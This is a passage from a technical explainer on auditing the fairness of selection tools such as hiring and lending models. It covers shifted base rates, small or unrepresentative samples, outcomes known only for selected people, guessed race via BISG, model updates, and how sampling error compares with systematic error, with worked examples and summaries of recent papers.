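An employer that wants only the parity gap can avoid the second term by running the tool on the new applications and comparing the selection rates. Putting the estimated base rate of 10% back into the formula just returns the 16% that the tool selected. The employer needs the base rate for quantities that depend on outcomes, such as the tool's accuracy in the new region.

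Asiaee and Aryan also use the estimates to correct the model's scores and set new thresholds. In one simulation, this reduced the parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0. Equalising selection rates on the new applications without correcting the scores reduced the gap to 2.3, so the correction added little. Both methods raised the equalized odds gap from about 3 points to 15.

The employer can partly check the assumption without outcomes from the new region. If the assumption holds, the distribution of group B's scores there must be a mixture of the old score distributions for good candidates and for the others. If no mixture fits, something besides the base rate has changed. A good fit does not prove the assumption, because a different kind of change could produce the same distribution.

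### Groups with too few rows

Having few members of group B in the test data widens the margin of error but does not bias the signed gap, as long as they are a random draw from B. Bias arises when some members of B, such as graduates, were more likely to be included than others.

Under-representation in the training data has a different effect, because it changes the model. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, separate two versions of the problem:

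- Sample size bias is the gap of models trained on a given number of rows, minus the gap of models trained on unlimited data (in practice, the largest training set available).
- Underrepresentation bias is the gap of models trained with a given split between the groups, minus the gap of models trained with the population's split.

For the first, they trained models on random samples of increasing size, from 10 to 2,000 rows for the COMPAS data. For the second, they fixed the training set's size, for example at 1,000 rows, and varied the groups' shares of it, including shares well below 1%. They drew 30 samples for each setting, used three public datasets and five kinds of classifier, and tested the models on population-sized datasets.

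Both biases were largest for the smallest or most lopsided training sets, but they did not always widen the gap. Zhioua and colleagues altered the Adult data so that 90% of men and 10% of women had the positive outcome. Models trained on few rows had smaller gaps than models trained on many, and the sample size bias reached 38 points. The bias was close to zero when men and women had equal outcome rates. They attribute the smaller gaps to models making little use of a person's sex when trained on few rows and learning to rely on it as the data grow. An extreme split between the groups also reduced the gap when the disparity in the data was large, but increased it when the disparity was small.

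Zhioua and colleagues describe this as underestimating discrimination. But the small gap of a model trained on little data is real, because they measured it on the whole population. The mistake would be to assume that a model trained on more data will have the same gap, as a firm might if it audited a pilot version and then retrained it on ten times as many records.

Collecting more rows from the scarce group did not reliably shrink the gaps. The researchers trained on 100 men and between 2 and 100 women, drawn at random from the Dutch census, and most gaps grew as they added women. Adding only women with the positive outcome shrank the gaps, but then the training data no longer reflected the population.

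They recommend measuring gaps in AUROC or the overall error rate, which varied less with the training data. This is weak advice for an auditor, because a measure that misses real changes can also be steady. For example, two groups can have the same overall error rate even if a tool wrongly rejects more of group B and wrongly selects more of group A.

### Outcomes known only for some people

An employer sees job performance only for the people it hires, and a lender sees repayment only for the people it lends to. Suppose half of the good candidates in each group have conventional CVs and half have unusual ones. A hiring tool finds 90% of the good candidates with conventional CVs and 50% of those with unusual ones, so its true positive rate is 70% in both groups. If past managers hired mostly conventional candidates from group B, so that 80% of B's good candidates with known outcomes have conventional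 CVs, B's measured rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. If the managers hired equally from both kinds of candidate in group A, A's measured rate is 70%, and the employer measures a 12-point gap that does not exist in the population.

The problem is worse if the employer has hired only the people the tool selected. The employer then knows outcomes only for those people, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups and the measured gap is always zero.

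De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, correct such errors by weighting the labelled people. In the example, each conventional candidate from B gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each unusual one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 90% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 50% = 70%, which is correct.

In practice nobody knows the right mix of candidates, so the method estimates it from an unlabelled sample that represents the population. It assumes that truly positive people consist of several overlapping types, that truly negative people do too, and that selection changes only how common each type is. It models each type's features with a bell-shaped distribution, fits these distributions to the labelled and unlabelled rows together, and calculates the weights from the fit. The weighted rates give corrected gaps in true positive rates, false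 positive rates and predictive parity. One version weights only the labelled people in the group concerned. Another reweights everyone with a label to resemble that group, which gives a small group more data and works even if the labelled rows do not record people's groups.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 25,000 rows, with outcomes for either a tenth or half of the rows. Under the strongest selection, the average error of the uncorrected gaps reached 25 to 40 points. The average error of the corrected gaps grew only slightly as selection became stronger. The version that uses all the labelled rows also beat the method of Ji and colleagues, which assumes that the labelled people are a random sample. The test conditions favoured the method, because the researchers generated the data from the same kind of model that it fits and gave it the true number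 of types.

They then applied it to MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from ClinVar, a database that often omits patients' ancestry, and the unlabelled ones came from 851,704 variants recorded in only one ancestry group in a general-population database. Every estimated gap between Europeans and the four other groups was below 2.1 points. The largest equal opportunity gap was 1.1 points, with true positive rates of 56.6% and 55.5%. After a Bonferroni correction, 15 of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant. The true gaps are unknown, so the result depends on the model of selection being right.

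Weighting cannot help if some kind of candidate never appears among the labelled people. If past managers hired none of the unusual candidates, the data contain no such people to give a larger weight to. The employer would have to learn some of these candidates' outcomes, for example by hiring a few rejected applicants at random.

### Guessed group membership

Organisations often do not know people's race, so US regulators have relied on estimates in lending cases, including one against Ally Bank in 2013. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from the self-reported race of people with the same surname and the racial make-up of the area where the person lives.

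An auditor can use these probabilities as weights. A person with a 60% chance of being in group B then counts as 0.6 of a member. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive the error this causes in large samples. For a group's miss rate, the share of truly positive people the tool rejects, it is

error = ( (1 − r) × R × e₁ − r × (1 − R) × e₂ ) / s

where r is the group's measured miss rate, R is everyone's miss rate and s is the group's true share of all truly positive people. The term e₁ is the average amount by which the probabilities overstate membership of the group among people the tool missed, and e₂ is the same average among people it found.

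Suppose r and R are both 30% and the group makes up 10% of truly positive people. If the probabilities are 2 points too low among missed people and 2 points too high among found people, the estimate is 8.4 points too low, and the group's true miss rate is 38.4%. If the probabilities are 2 points too high among both, the errors cancel. Guesses distort the estimate most when their errors are related to the tool's mistakes, and dividing by s makes the distortion larger for small groups.

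The auditor cannot observe e₁ and e₂, so Wastvedt and colleagues recalculate the rate over a plausible range of their values and report the widest interval, which accounts for sampling error. They also prove a limit on the error under an extra assumption. Calculating this limit requires an outside estimate of the share of the group that is truly positive. In the example, the limit is 10.4 points.

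Another approach is to assign each person to the most likely group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that this mixes the groups' results. If a tool selects 30% of A and 24% of B, the gap is 6 points. If a fifth of the people labelled B are really from A, the selection rate for that label rises to 25.2%, and the measured gap shrinks to at most 4.8 points. Errors can also widen the measured gap when they are related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues found both effects in North Carolina car insurance, where the errors varied with neighbourhoods' racial composition and economic conditions.

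*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that a tool can treat the guessed groups equally and still treat the true groups unequally. Guesses can work well in some cases. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) audited income in the Adult data with people's race hidden, estimating disparities from probabilities alone. For the combination of racial gaps that the probabilities measured best, the estimate was 3.4 points (standard error 1.7), compared with 2.8 points using the recorded races.

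### Models that change after the audit

An audit describes the model that the auditor tested, and retraining can change the gap. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* proposes audits that allow for such changes. The firm tells the auditor which family of models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for models in that family with the same parity gap as the current one. For a family of M models, the number of people needed is of order

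(18/ε²) × ln(8M/δ)

where ε is the tolerated error. Taking the constants as printed, a family of 1,000 models, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence require about 86,000 people. By the union bound described earlier, about 4,200 people in each group are enough to measure all 1,000 gaps to within 5 points. Most of the difference comes from looseness in the proof.

For infinite families, the paper replaces the number of models with the "SP dimension", which measures how many selection patterns a family can produce on a set of people, counting patterns that treat the groups alike as one. Straight lines can divide three points in the plane in eight ways, but only five differ in how they treat two groups. The number of people needed grows in proportion to this dimension divided by ε², apart from logarithmic factors. If a family can produce every pattern on sets of any size, no finite audit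 is enough.

On real data, the text reports errors consistently below half a point, but the summary table gives 2.3 points on COMPAS after 1,000 people.

The guarantee fails if the firm chooses a model outside the declared family. It also covers only the population the auditor sampled, so it does not extend to a change in who applies. A simpler option is for the auditor to keep the test rows secret and run each new version of the model on them, widening the margin to account for the number of versions tested. This works as long as the firm does not use the results to design the next version.

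### Auditing every decision

Some firms can audit every decision they made. If the employer's 2,100 applicants were everyone who applied last year, one view is that the measured gap has no sampling error. Survey statistics supports this view, because when an auditor checks a random n of N records, the usual standard error is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). Checking half the records reduces the standard error by 29%, and checking all of them reduces it to zero, so last year's gap was exactly 6 points.

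But people usually audit a tool to learn about its future decisions. An employer deciding whether to keep the tool wants to know how it will treat next year's applicants. For that purpose, last year's applicants are a sample of the people who might apply, so the margin of 8.6 points applies again. Next year's measured gap is even less certain because it will have its own sampling error. If next year's applicants are similar in number, the margin on a forecast of their gap is about 12.2 points.

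The reply is right for most audits, since firms and regulators use them to decide whether a tool should stay in use, but a court counting the people who lost a job offer last year needs no interval. The 8.6 points are also a minimum, because next year's applicants may differ from last year's in ways that chance does not explain. A record of every decision is complete only for selection rates, because error rates also depend on the outcomes of rejected applicants, which are still missing.

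### Which error is larger?

Systematic error matters more relative to sampling error in larger audits. The table assumes that the tool selects 30% of group A and 24% of group B in the source population, that the sample includes 20,000 members of A, and that the gap in the source population differs from the gap of interest by 2 percentage points.

| Members of group B | Margin of error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the gap of interest |
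|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 points | 92% |
| 500 | 3.8 points | 82% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 70% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 4% |

A systematic error of 2 points hardly matters with 100 members of B, but with 10,000 it makes the interval almost always miss the population value. The standard error is about as large as this systematic error when the sample has roughly 470 members of B.

Wastvedt and colleagues used simulated samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people to compare sampling error with the error from guessing people's groups. Sampling error was larger in most scenarios, except when group membership was strongly related to the outcome in ways that the guesses did not capture. They expect sampling error to be the larger one for small groups too, but that is less certain because each simulated group was about half the population and real guesses are worse for some small groups. BISG's AUROC is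 between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups but 0.61 for American Indian and Alaska Native people.

An auditor can estimate the size of a systematic error by looking for signs of each cause:

- If the gap varies between cities or months by more than sampling error explains, it will probably change again in a new place.
- If the tool selects people with known outcomes at a different rate from everyone else, the labelled people are not a random draw.
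- If some people have reported their own race, the auditor can compare the guesses with their answers, separately for people the tool selected and rejected.

The most direct check is a small random sample from the place of use. In the first example, 200 applicants per group from the new region would estimate the parity gap with a standard error of 3.9 points. That is more accurate than the test on 20,000 people from the old region, which was off by 6 points.
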